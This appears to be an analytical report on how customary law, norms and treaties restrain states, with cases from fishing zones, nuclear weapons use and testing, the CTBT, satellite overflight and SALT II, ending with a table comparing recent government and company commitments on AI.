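The practice of specially affected states matters more than that of other states. These are the states most involved in an activity or most likely to be concerned by a rule. Determining whether a customary rule on navigation exists, for example, requires looking at the practice of coastal states and of the states where ships are registered. The International Law Commission adds that the term does not refer to a state's power. With advanced weapons, being specially affected is hard to separate from being powerful, because the few states that have such weapons are usually powerful. The states they might attack with these weapons could also claim to be specially affected.

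To qualify as a persistent objector, a state must openly oppose a rule while it is still forming and repeat its objection whenever silence might look like consent. An objection first made after the rule exists comes too late. Some states, for example, opposed the emerging rule that let coastal states claim a 12-mile territorial sea because they did not want anyone to enforce the wider limit against them. An objector that drops its objection becomes bound by the rule.

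A customary rule doesn't form if many states object, because there is then no general practice. If only one state objects, the rule still binds the others, but this may not help much if the objector is the state whose restraint matters most. Objecting in public can be awkward, however. For example, a government that wants to keep a weapons programme secret cannot easily announce that it rejects a ban on those weapons.

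### Why decades without nuclear use did not create a ban

In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Nobody had used one in war for almost fifty years, so the case was a good test of whether long restraint is enough to create customary law.

In its advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice (1996) first looked for a ban on nuclear weapons in treaties. Some states argued that old prohibitions on poison and poisonous gas covered nuclear weapons, but the Court replied that the parties had never understood them that way. Under the treaties that made Latin America and the South Pacific nuclear-free zones, nuclear powers had promised not to use nuclear weapons against members. But they had reserved the right to use them in certain circumstances, and none of the members had objected.

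The Court then considered custom. States that considered nuclear weapons illegal argued that consistent non-use since 1945 showed a belief that the law forbade their use. Other states replied that the circumstances that might justify using them had not arisen. These states had always reserved the right to use nuclear weapons in self-defence, and their policy of deterrence depended on it. The Court noted that states disagreed profoundly about what the record meant and said it could not find *opinio juris*.

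UN resolutions did not settle the matter either. The General Assembly had repeatedly declared nuclear use illegal since 1961, but several of the resolutions drew large numbers of negative votes and abstentions. The Court also noted that the 1961 resolution based the illegality of nuclear weapons on general rules of war, which suggested that there was no specific ban to cite. The Court thought that a belief in illegality was emerging, but that "still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence" kept it from becoming a customary rule.

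The Court still held that using nuclear weapons would usually violate the laws of war, which among other things protect civilians. But the judges split seven to seven, and on the president's casting vote the Court said it could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them in self-defence when its survival was at stake.

The Court's reasoning about custom seems right, but it makes custom hard to use as a restraint on weapons. The nuclear taboo that Tannenwald describes is a belief that first use is wrong, and an official can believe that without thinking first use is illegal. Deterrence also requires a state to tell everyone that it might use its weapons. If its threats work, the state adds to the record of non-use while still insisting that it has a right to use them.

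Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026) traces the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons partly to the Court's finding that no universal ban existed. Negotiators adopted the treaty in 2017, and it took effect in January 2021. The United States, Britain and France immediately announced that they would never join it and would not accept any claim that it contributed to customary law. If a customary ban emerges, they can cite this statement as an early objection.

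### How 200 miles became law

Custom changed much faster at sea. For nearly two centuries, the usual rule gave a coastal state control of about the first three miles from its shore and let anyone fish beyond them. By the end of the 1970s, a coastal state could claim exclusive fishing rights out to 200 nautical miles, an area called an exclusive economic zone. Barrett (2024), in *Property Rights to the World's (Linear) Ocean Fisheries in Customary International Law*, calculates that these zones cover about 40% of the ocean. The zones contained about 99% of the world's commercial catch when states created them.

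In September 1945 President Harry Truman proclaimed that the United States could set up fishery conservation zones in the high seas off its coasts, and that any other state had the right to do the same on the same principles. He was in effect proposing a rule for everyone, as a state must if its claim is to become custom. But the United States did not at the time claim a zone of any particular size.

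Chile made the first specific claim in 1947, when its young whaling industry faced competition from foreign fleets. It chose 200 miles more or less by accident. A Chilean whaling company wanted 50 miles, but its lawyers said the figure needed a precedent. They found the Declaration of Panama of 1939, which created a zone meant to keep the Second World War away from American coasts. Franklin Roosevelt had drawn the edge of that zone himself, with a pencil and a ruler, some 300 to 500 miles out. The company relied on a map in a Chilean publication that wrongly showed the edge at 200 miles, and Chile's president did not check it.

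Peru and Ecuador made similar claims, and the three countries restated them together in the Santiago Declaration of 1952. The United States objected, no other country joined them, and the law did not yet change.

Iceland extended its fishing limit in smaller steps, to 4 miles in 1952, 12 in 1958 and 50 in 1972. Britain protested because its boats had fished there for centuries. Icelandic patrol boats cut British trawlers' nets, and the Royal Navy sent frigates to protect them. The two governments settled the disputes through bilateral agreements, so Iceland's claims did not change the rule for anyone else. In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that Iceland could not enforce its 50-mile limit against Britain.

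By then the old rule was already losing support. In 1972 Kenya had proposed an exclusive economic zone to the UN committee on the seabed, though at the time it still looked as though 12 miles might become the general fishing limit. Iceland claimed 200 miles in 1975, which set off another confrontation with Britain. The following year, states at the UN's Law of the Sea conference recognised coastal states' right to such a zone, and the United States claimed one. Britain extended its own fishing limit to 200 miles in 1977. By 1979 support for 200 miles had grown tenfold.

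The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention allows coastal states to claim an exclusive economic zone, a rule that had arguably already become custom by then. The United States claims a zone even though it has never ratified the convention. The rule does not require states to claim one. France and Spain claimed zones in the Atlantic but for decades not in the Mediterranean, because they feared that their neighbours would claim zones there too.

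Barrett offers two explanations for the timing. In the 1960s and early 1970s, fishing companies built powerful fleets that could work far from home, with larger nets and in some cases factories on board. Decolonisation also helped triple the number of UN members between 1945 and 1978, and the new states had no loyalty to rules made before they existed.

The zones show that custom can change within a decade, even when major powers resist at first. They are a less obvious example of restraint, since every coastal state that supported the rule gained from it and the burden fell mainly on states that fished off other states' coasts. But Barrett argues that custom also restrained the coastal states themselves by keeping them from claiming even more.

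### The sceptics' case

The American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argued in *A Theory of Customary International Law* (1999) that custom has no independent effect on what states do. They thought the behaviour that lawyers attribute to custom usually has a simpler explanation.

One such explanation is coincidence of interest. A country without an ocean-going fishing fleet won't fish in distant waters, whether or not the law forbids it. Another is coercion, in which a strong state makes weaker ones behave as it wants. States may also cooperate in pairs. For example, each protects the other's diplomats because the other could mistreat its own. If enough pairs do this, it looks like a universal rule of diplomatic immunity, but each government may be thinking only about the other state in its pair. Goldsmith and Posner also allow for pairs that only need to coordinate, where neither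 state would gain by acting differently from the other.

They doubted that custom could get many states to cooperate when each would gain by cheating. If they are right, custom can do little for mutual restraint, because the N-state game is this kind of problem. Restraint would survive only where states did not want to breach it or where someone powerful forced them to hold back.

Guzman's *The Promise of International Law* (2006) reviews the book in which Goldsmith and Posner later developed the argument. Guzman agrees that scholars should treat states as rational and self-interested, but objects that Goldsmith and Posner sometimes write as if they had proved this assumption. Rational states might still obey a law if breaking it had consequences. A handful of case studies also cannot show that custom never matters, and a single good counterexample would refute that claim.

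Some of the case studies are also open to dispute. One concerns the rule of "free ships, free goods", which protected enemy cargo on neutral ships from seizure. Guzman cites the legal scholar David Golove, who examined disputes between the United States and Britain during the American Civil War and concluded that custom had mattered a good deal. Golove complained that Goldsmith and Posner had inferred governments' motives from events instead of using the plentiful records of what officials were thinking.

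### Can repeated dealings sustain a custom?

Norman and Trachtman, in *The Customary International Law Game* (2005), reply that Goldsmith and Posner draw a false contrast between law and self-interest. A law can change which actions serve a state's interests. If other states retaliate against a state that breaks a rule, or stop trusting it, a selfish government has a reason to comply.

Their basic example is a prisoner's dilemma between two states. Each gets 3 if both comply and 2 if neither does, while a state that breaches alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. If they play once, both breach. If they play indefinitely and a breach ends cooperation for good, a state can get 3 in every round, or 4 once and 2 from then on. It does better to comply if it values the next round more than half as much as the present one.

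Norman and Trachtman extend this reasoning to many states and list eight conditions that affect whether it works. States are more likely to comply if they are patient, deal with one another often, expect to go on doing so, can see who is cheating, and have other relationships at stake. Compliance also depends on how many states are involved, how much a state gains by cheating, and how the gains from complying or cheating change as more states take part. It is hardest to sustain when each additional state that complies makes cheating more profitable, as in a cartel. It is slightly easier to sustain in the N-state game, where a state that breaches always gains 0.7, however many others comply.

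They also give *opinio juris* a practical role. By accepting a rule as law, states define what counts as cooperation and connect the rule to the rest of international law. A state that breaks the rule then also puts its dealings under other rules at risk. In the N-state game, a breach would no longer benefit the state if it lost more than 0.7 in those dealings.

This makes it plausible that custom could restrain many states, which is all Norman and Trachtman set out to show. They do not test the theory with data. The theory also relies on other states being willing to punish a breach, but in Barrett's work on treaties, large groups preferred to forgive the offender and resume cooperating.

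Barrett raises a different objection, that it is hard to tell behaviour that custom supports from behaviour that states would have arrived at without it. If fear of retaliation is enough to make states cooperate, they might cooperate without any law. Norman and Trachtman can answer that law helps states know which behaviour to expect and links one rule with others. But observing cooperation alone does not show how much of it those effects explain. Showing that custom matters requires a case where states would behave differently without it.

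### Choosing a rule for everyone

Barrett tries to find such a case with a model of the ocean. The model compares what countries do when each chooses a fishing zone independently with what they do when their claims have to become customary law.

He imagines the ocean as a set of lines, like the spokes of a wheel. Each country has a port at the outer end of one spoke, and its boats can sail to the centre and out along the others. Countries pay for each boat and for the distance it sails. With customary law, the game has three stages:

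1. Each country claims a fishing zone of whatever width it likes.
2. If countries generally claim the same width, that width becomes law for all of them. If they do not, the old rule stands.
3. Each country decides how many boats to send and how far they should go.

When countries choose independently, each sets its own zone in a single stage and assumes the others will not change theirs in response.

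The most interesting result concerns fish such as tuna, which roam the whole ocean. A country that closes its waters to foreign boats reduces their catch, which leaves more fish for its own fleet, and that fleet can still fish wherever the sea is open. Every country has this incentive, so they all close their waters and no open sea is left.

All the countries end up worse off. Tuna swim from zone to zone, so the countries are still fishing the same stock, and each still has a reason to catch too many. Each fleet can also now fish only in its own zone, so it needs more boats to make a given catch.

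Barrett derives the effect algebraically, and an example with four countries shows how large it can be. Suppose a boat costs 5% of what it could earn by fishing the entire ocean when the stock is full, and sailing the entire ocean costs another 15%. Barrett's formulas then give these profits, scaled so that each country earns 64 in an open sea.

| Who closes their waters | Country A's profit | Profit of each other country |
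|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 64 | 64 |
| Only A | 72 | 59 |
| Everyone except A | 12 | 72 |
| Everyone | 42 | 42 |

A gains 8 by closing its waters if the others leave theirs open, and 30 if the others close theirs. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and countries that choose independently each end up with 42.

Under customary law, A knows that its claim will become law only if the other countries make the same claim, so it cannot get the 72 it would receive as the only country with a zone. It has to choose between nobody closing their waters, which gives it 64, and everybody closing them, which gives it 42. The other countries also prefer 64 to 42, so the sea stays open. Barrett concludes that without custom, countries would have enclosed the whole ocean.

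When fish stay close to shore, a zone that keeps foreign boats out makes each country the sole owner of its stock, which ends the competition to catch the fish first. Once foreign fleets find it profitable to come, countries would therefore choose such zones with or without customary law.

Any zone wide enough to drive the foreign boats away serves its purpose. This explains why states could settle on the arbitrary figure of 200 miles, which was already well known from Chile's claim. The limit jumped instead of growing gradually because widening a zone achieves little until the foreign fleets leave.

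Goldsmith and Posner used the three-mile territorial sea as one of their examples. Barrett agrees that custom and self-interest can coincide close to shore, but says Goldsmith and Posner ignored the freedom of the seas beyond the three-mile limit, where custom and self-interest conflict.

### Does the real ocean fit the model?

Barrett's main evidence that custom restrains countries is the Grand Banks, a rich fishing area off eastern Canada. Parts of it lie just beyond the 200-mile limit, and foreign fleets had overfished them for years. If Canada were simply following its own interests, it should have extended its zone, but in 2002 a parliamentary committee rejected a proposal to take control of these areas. The committee noted that few other countries would benefit from a rule allowing this, which is close to how governments reason in Barrett's model.

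This is good evidence that officials considered the rule as well as the fish, but Canada may also have feared how the European Union would react. Canada had also enforced beyond 200 miles in 1995, when it seized a Spanish trawler just outside the limit, though it did not claim the waters as its own.

The model's countries are also identical, so they all prefer the same rule. In practice, countries whose fleets fish far from home want open seas, while coastal states may want to keep those fleets out. When Barrett adds this conflict to the model, the outcome depends on which side is more powerful and may not be the best one overall.

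The United States argued that coastal states' zones should not cover tuna, which its boats caught off Chile, Ecuador and Peru. Those countries fined the boats and seized their catches, and the American government reimbursed the owners so that they would keep fishing there. Both sides knew that giving in would strengthen the other's legal position. Many of the boats eventually moved to the western Pacific, but the island states there held together, and the Soviet Union was willing to negotiate with them for access. In 1987 the United States agreed to pay the islands for fishing rights, and in 1991 it dropped its exception for tuna.

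Goldsmith and Posner could fairly call much of this coercion, but the small island states' victory over a superpower would be hard to explain by military strength alone. The islands controlled the waters that held most of the region's tuna, and by 1987 a widely accepted rule also supported their position.

Barrett's model rests on the assumption that countries will obey a rule once it is law, and Barrett leaves compliance and enforcement for later research. This is a reasonable simplification for fishing zones. A zone is worth little if foreign boats ignore it, so a country that claims one needs others to recognise the claim. A state that builds a forbidden weapon, however, can threaten its neighbours with it whether or not they think it is lawful. In the model, the threat that others will treat a claim as void keeps the sea open, but that kind of threat would do little to stop an arms race.

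### A challenge to the result

The economist Spencer Banzhaf disputes the claim that an open sea is better than an enclosed one for roaming fish. In his August 2026 comment, *Are Open Access Fisheries Really Preferable?*, he accepts Barrett's explanations of when the zones appeared and why states chose 200 miles, but argues that the efficiency result depends on two restrictive assumptions.

In Barrett's model, a boat passes over each stretch of water once on its way out, so a country that has closed its waters can fish them harder only by buying more boats. Banzhaf lets boats cover the same water repeatedly. With four countries, each can then work its own quarter of the ocean four times instead of sailing through all four quarters once, for the same catch at the same cost. In the example above, every country would earn 64 whether the sea was open or closed.

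Barrett also assumes that boats do not get in one another's way, except by reducing the total stock of fish. Banzhaf adds a local effect, so that each extra bit of fishing in one place brings in less than the last. In open waters, part of that loss falls on other countries, and each country fishes too much. In its own zone, a country bears the whole loss and fishes less. With this change, total profits are highest when countries enclose the entire ocean. (Banzhaf's proof also leaves out the fixed cost of boats. That cost is what made enclosure expensive in Barrett's model, but it no longer does so once boats can go over the same water again.)

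Banzhaf's assumptions seem more realistic on both points, since real boats can circle and do crowd one another. The comment is about efficiency, but it also weakens Barrett's case that custom restrains states. If every country would be better off with the ocean fully enclosed, countries would choose enclosure when setting a universal rule and, presumably, when acting independently. Customary law would then not be restraining anyone, and something else would have to explain why the high seas are still open.

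One possible explanation is the cost of policing. Banzhaf points out that open access can be the better arrangement when keeping others out is expensive, and that these costs have probably fallen over time. Neither model includes them. The Grand Banks case still supports Barrett's argument because it does not depend on which regime is more efficient, but it is only one case.

### Rules that custom can carry

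Even in Barrett's account, freedom of the seas does not stop overfishing. The direct remedy would be to limit how much each country fishes. Barrett argues that custom does not do this because the right amount differs between stocks and changes with the ecology, technology and economics of fishing, so no simple rule could state it for every country and every year.

A 200-mile zone avoids this difficulty because, unlike a catch limit, it does not have to be exactly right. A limit that suited cod off Iceland would be useless for Pacific tuna, and might be wrong for the cod a few years later. Custom also changes rarely, while states often renegotiate treaties, so they try to agree on catches through regional fisheries organisations, whose record Barrett calls generally disappointing.

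Custom can ban something outright more easily than it can ration it. The Law of the Sea Convention gives countries the main say over salmon that spawn in their rivers. States have largely accepted that nobody may fish for these salmon on the high seas without those countries' agreement, and this rule, which needs no annual catch limit, has probably become custom. The customary duty to prevent cross-border harm is also general, leaving states to work out how much care is enough in each case.

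By this standard, a ban on using nuclear weapons is simple enough that it could become customary law if the states that have them accepted it as law. New START's limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads is too specific. The number suited two particular arsenals at a particular time, and only a negotiated agreement could have set it.

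## When do states use a treaty, a norm or custom, and how do the three combine?

A government can propose a treaty or announce a pledge, but it cannot create a custom by itself. Most lasting restraints depend on more than one of these tools, and the mix changes over time. The table compares their usual forms.

| | Treaty | Norm | Customary law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of formation | Often years of negotiation and ratification | Days for a pledge, sometimes decades for wide acceptance | Usually decades, occasionally a few years |
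| Precision | As high as the negotiators want | Low, so an obvious line helps | Low, so simple rules work best |
| Whom it binds | States that consent | No state legally, though any state may face pressure | All states except persistent objectors |
| Verification | Can include inspections and exchanges of data | Whatever states and outsiders can observe | Whatever states and outsiders can observe |
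| Ease of exit | Fairly easy, with notice, if there is an exit clause | Easy at any time | Hard for one state alone once the rule exists |
| Cost of breach | Lost reputation, suspension by other parties, occasionally a set penalty | Condemnation, and the risk that others follow | Lost reputation, legal claims, perhaps retaliation |

### Why states often avoid treaties

*Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, by the political scientist Charles Lipson (1991), argues that the main advantage of a treaty is credibility. By long convention, a state that signs a treaty stakes its national reputation on keeping it. Lipson says governments often prefer informal deals because they avoid a visible pledge, need no ratification, can be made quickly and quietly, and are easier to change or abandon.

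States may choose an informal understanding over a treaty when they need speed or secrecy. Lipson cites figures showing that the 1963 test ban took eight years to complete and SALT II took seven, and the US Senate never approved SALT II. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasted about two weeks. To help end it, the United States privately told the Soviet Union that it expected to remove its missiles from Turkey. The two governments could not have kept this secret in a treaty, because ratification is public and states register their treaties with the United Nations.

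Informal deals also tend to be vague. Lipson describes an understanding between American and Israeli intelligence agencies, which cooperated while each expected some spying from the other. American officials thought Israel went well beyond this by running a paid agent inside their government, but that was hard to call a violation because nobody had specified how much spying was allowed.

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, a 2000 article by the legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal, compares rules by how binding they are (obligation), how exactly they state what is required (precision), and how far a third party has authority to interpret and apply them (delegation). Hard law is strong on all three, while soft law is weaker on at least one. New START, for example, was binding and precise, but the United States and Russia judged each other's compliance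 themselves.

Soft law is easier to agree on and limits a state's sovereignty less. It also lets states that don't yet know what burdens a rule will impose start with a loose version and tighten it later. A state that breaks a solemn promise loses reputation, and no other state gains what it loses, so governments that expect violations may all prefer a weaker promise.

States can also write their promises into a formal treaty but leave enforcement informal. *What's left out and why?* studies informal punishment by predicting which agreements should need punishment provisions, then identifying which of those have none.

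A norm may be enough to sustain mutual restraint if states can detect a breach without help and would gain little from committing one. If they need inspectors or numerical limits, they need a treaty, and they then face the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe between detecting cheating and exposing secrets.

### Nuclear testing before 1990

States have tried almost every combination of these tools to restrain nuclear testing. In 1954 an American test in the Marshall Islands spread fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and public opposition to testing grew. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, without a treaty or inspectors, while they negotiated a ban.

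This first moratorium lasted almost three years. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower said the United States was no longer bound by it, though he promised to give notice before testing. France, which had not promised to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 with little warning, and the next month it set off the largest bomb ever tested.

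The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Underground tests were harder to identify, because a small one looks much like an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three, so the treaty did not ban underground tests.

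As IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) points out, the nuclear powers then kept developing weapons by testing underground. About three-quarters of all nuclear tests have been underground. The treaty therefore did little to slow the arms race, but it greatly reduced fallout, which was the main way testing harmed people in other countries.

France and China refused to join the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its tests in the Pacific. French leaders then said publicly that their 1974 series would be the last in the atmosphere. The Court ruled that these statements legally bound France, so it did not have to decide whether custom already banned such tests. A state can therefore make its own pledge legally binding without a treaty or a general practice, if it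 clearly intends to be bound.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty restrained the three states that had negotiated it. It may have affected France and China indirectly, by making atmospheric tests look illegitimate. But both could move their tests underground, so they gave up little by ending atmospheric ones.

### A treaty that never took effect

The end of the Cold War reduced the demand for new warheads. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, when Congress imposed a moratorium. France also paused testing but began a final series in 1995, which drew protests and boycotts around the world. France ended the series in early 1996 after six of the eight planned tests, and China carried out its last test that July.

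By the time negotiators completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, or CTBT, all five recognised nuclear powers had stopped testing or were about to. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. India blocked it at the negotiating conference in Geneva, where every member had to agree, so the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which approved it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3.

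The CTBT can take effect only when 44 named states with nuclear technology have ratified it. Kommersant reports that by November 2026 it had 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, but it lacked ratification by nine of the 44. Of these nine, the United States, China, Russia, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed the treaty, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Opponents doubted that other countries' compliance could be verified and that American weapons would stay reliable without tests.

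The entry rule gives each of the 44 states a veto. In Barrett's model, states that want a treaty would drop such a clause and go ahead without the holdouts. The CTBT's supporters have partly gone ahead by setting up an organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, to prepare for the treaty. It already runs a worldwide monitoring network. According to CTBTO (2026), 307 of the planned 337 facilities are certified and operating. They monitor the ground, oceans and air for shock waves, and sample the air for radioactive particles. But the treaty's on-site inspections cannot begin until it takes effect.

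The CTBT also has some legal force already, because a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose. In 2016 the five recognised nuclear powers jointly said that a nuclear test would defeat the object and purpose of the CTBT, as the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) notes. This duty does not apply to the three states that never signed, which are the only states known to have tested since the treaty opened for signature.

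India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Both faced sanctions and widespread condemnation, then announced moratoria on testing, which they have kept. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. The monitoring network detected all six tests, according to Gaukhar Mukhatzhanova and Sanaa Alvira (2026) of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept testing until it said in 2018 that it had no further need to. It has not tested since, probably for reasons other than the norm against testing, which it had ignored for eleven years.

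### How much of the restraint comes from the ban?

States have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The test ban treaty cannot account for the whole decline, because the states that had tested most were already stopping when they signed it.

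The United States has carried out more than half of all nuclear tests and has excellent computer simulations. Lynn Rusten's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (2026) reports that the US secretaries of energy and defence have certified every year since 1996 that the country has no technical need to test. Rusten argues that the United States and Russia would lose most from a return to testing, since countries with less experience would catch up. For these two, the moratorium looks rather like the coincidence of interest that Goldsmith and Posner describe.

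China's restraint is harder to explain this way. It has carried out only 45 known tests and is expanding its arsenal, so Rusten thinks it would gain more than the United States or Russia if all three resumed testing. But she also thinks China is very unlikely to test first while the other two hold back. Its restraint makes sense if it expects its own tests to lead them to test too, and it would also face objections from the many countries that support the ban.

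Custom seems to contribute little to the restraint on nuclear testing. Governments call their moratoria "voluntary", which suggests that they do not regard them as legally required. When a signatory to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty accepts a legal duty not to test, that duty can come from its signature, so its acceptance is weak evidence of a customary rule that binds all states. A customary ban on atmospheric tests is more plausible, since no state has tested in the atmosphere for more than forty years.

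### The moratorium since 2023

In November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification of the CTBT. It said it wanted the same status as the United States, which had signed but never ratified, and promised not to test unless the United States did. Russia remains a signatory. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, told Kommersant that Russia completed the last of its 32 monitoring facilities in December 2023 and still sends their data to Vienna.

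Donald Trump announced in October 2025 that he had ordered the testing of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said within days that this did not include nuclear explosions, but Vladimir Putin told his military to prepare options for resuming tests. That autumn the United States voted for the first time against the UN's annual resolution supporting the CTBT, which passed by 168 votes to 1.

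In February 2026 an American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. China called the accusation groundless, as Liang reported in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026). The monitoring network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart on the day of the alleged test. Both were far below the size at which it can confidently identify a nuclear explosion, which is equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT, or roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, said it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

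DiNanno said that China had hidden its testing by "decoupling", which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. In hard rock like that at the Chinese site, this could make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, according to a US National Academies report that Liang cites. A 300-tonne explosion would then look like one of 8 to 15 tonnes. Tests of a few hundred tonnes can still help to improve some weapon designs, so the gap in detection matters. (The network may do better at known test sites, where scientists can compare a new signal with old ones.)

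The treaty's inspections could help to settle this kind of dispute, at least if inspectors arrived quickly. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, practised an inspection in Namibia, but they still have no right to carry out a real one.

The United States is relying more on its own monitoring. On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant suggested that independent detection would let the United States accuse a rival of testing first and then resume testing itself. Better detection could also deter cheating, but other governments would have to trust evidence that only the United States had collected.

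As a less formal remedy, the nuclear powers could let one another watch the experiments they still conduct at their test sites. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, proposed that visitors bring radiation detectors to check that no self-sustaining chain reaction takes place. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) recommends such voluntary measures and reports that the Trump administration took no active steps towards explosive tests in 2026. But according to Comănescu's *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (2026), the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said in November that it would be too optimistic to rule out a return to testing.

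Reciprocity now seems to be the immediate restraint on testing by the United States and Russia, since each says its actions will depend on the other's. The norm makes testing politically damaging. It still has some influence on China, which denied testing when it could have claimed a right to test. The treaty clearly defines what is banned, places a legal duty on signatories and provides most of the monitoring. However, if any one country resumed testing, the others have already prepared their justification for doing the same.

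### Satellites over foreign territory

Aircraft need permission to cross another country's airspace. The Soviet Union did not ask for permission when it launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and no government protested when the satellite passed overhead. This suited the Eisenhower administration, which was planning spy satellites. Four days after the launch, a senior defence official told Eisenhower that the Soviets might have helped the United States by accident.

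The Soviet Union argued that spying from space was illegal, but it dropped this argument in 1963, after launching its own spy satellites. That December the UN General Assembly unanimously declared space free for all states to explore and use. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made this principle binding on its parties and banned nuclear weapons in orbit.

For satellite overflight, practice came first, then general acceptance and finally a treaty. States had good reasons to tolerate overflight, since at first they could not stop it and many expected to benefit from it. They might well have gone on tolerating it without the treaty, but settled rules helped with later bargains. In the arms agreements of 1972, the superpowers promised not to interfere with the satellites and other outside means of monitoring that each used to check the other's compliance.

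### Keeping to SALT II without ratifying it

SALT II began as a treaty and became an informal pledge. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in 1979, but Carter asked the Senate to set it aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, and in May 1982 he still said that it "simply legitimizes an arms race". But later that month he promised not to undercut existing agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

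The pledge had some effect. In 1985 the United States took an old missile submarine out of service to stay within one of the limits when a new submarine went to sea. It accused the Soviet Union of violations, including work on a type of missile that the treaty banned. Yet it did not exceed the overall limits until late 1986, almost a year after the treaty would have expired anyway. Lipson notes that the United States still defended this step as a response to Soviet violations.

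Much of this restraint required little sacrifice because the limits closely matched what both sides were planning, as Downs and colleagues found. The treaty would also have required the Soviet Union to scrap about 250 older missile launchers and bombers, but it never took effect, so the Soviet Union did not have to make those cuts. Informal observance therefore preserved the easy limits without much of the deeper restraint the treaty would have required.

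### How one tool leads to another

Norms can precede law, as they did in space. This helps states when they negotiate the law, because they already know roughly what the rule will require them to give up and who will resist it.

A treaty rule can also become custom. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and biological weapons in war, but only among its parties, many of which reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Most international lawyers now think the ban on use binds every state as custom. A simple prohibition like this can become custom, but the inspection system of the Chemical Weapons Convention could not, because someone has to write its procedures and pay its inspectors.

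A failed treaty can leave a norm behind if the negotiations produced a clear limit that states still find useful. SALT II and the CTBT both left such norms, but the CTBT's has guided behaviour for much longer, probably because a ban on nuclear explosions does not go out of date as limits on particular arsenals do.

### When one tool weakens another

Shaffer and Pollack (2010) argue in *Hard Vs. Soft Law* that binding and non-binding rules can replace or complement each other, but can also work against each other. This happens, for instance, when a modest agreement removes the pressure for a better one. The 1963 test ban ended the fallout that people had been protesting against. Public interest then faded, and a comprehensive ban took another 33 years to negotiate.

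The testing moratoria may also have delayed ratification of the CTBT. While they hold, an American senator can oppose the treaty without appearing to favour nuclear tests, and the United States gets most of the treaty's benefits without accepting inspections. Nobody can say how much difference this makes, because the treaty's opponents in 1999 also had other objections. An informal pledge seems most likely to delay a treaty when it already gives reluctant states what they want. The 1963 declaration on space did not cause such a delay, because the main powers were willing to make the same promise binding.

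The November 2026 declaration by Trump, Xi and Putin carries the same risk. All three can present it as progress in reducing nuclear danger, though it doesn't commit them to arms talks. The Korea Times reported that Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed its statement that nobody should fight a nuclear war but said much more than rhetoric was needed.

Seeking a binding rule can also put a norm at risk. When states without nuclear weapons went to court over them and later negotiated a ban, the nuclear powers put their objections on record, which makes it harder for the nuclear taboo to become customary law.

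## What restraint on AI have governments and companies accepted so far?

Governments and companies have made promises about AI since 2024, but no AI treaty has taken effect. The table compares the main promises by what they forbid, whom they bind, how anyone would notice a breach and what would happen after one.

| Commitment | What it forbids | Whom it binds | How others would notice a breach | What would follow |
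|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | Uses of AI inconsistent with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Its parties, once five signatories have ratified (one has) | Oversight bodies in each country, reports to the other parties | Talks between the parties |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Leaving the decision to use nuclear weapons to AI | The United States and China, politically | Leaks or spying | Nothing specified |
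| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Nothing, though it implies a duty to warn | The United States and China, politically | The other country finds out for itself | Nothing specified |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | Major military operations with no human involved | The United States and China, politically | Leaks, spying or evidence from the battlefield | Nothing specified |
| Geneva mandate on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Nothing yet | 128 states, which agreed to work on a text | Not applicable | Not applicable |
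| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Developing or deploying a model whose severe risks the company cannot contain | 20 companies, voluntarily | What the companies publish, and leaks | Bad publicity |
| Calls to pace AI, September 2026 | Nothing specific | Nobody | Not applicable | Not applicable |

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

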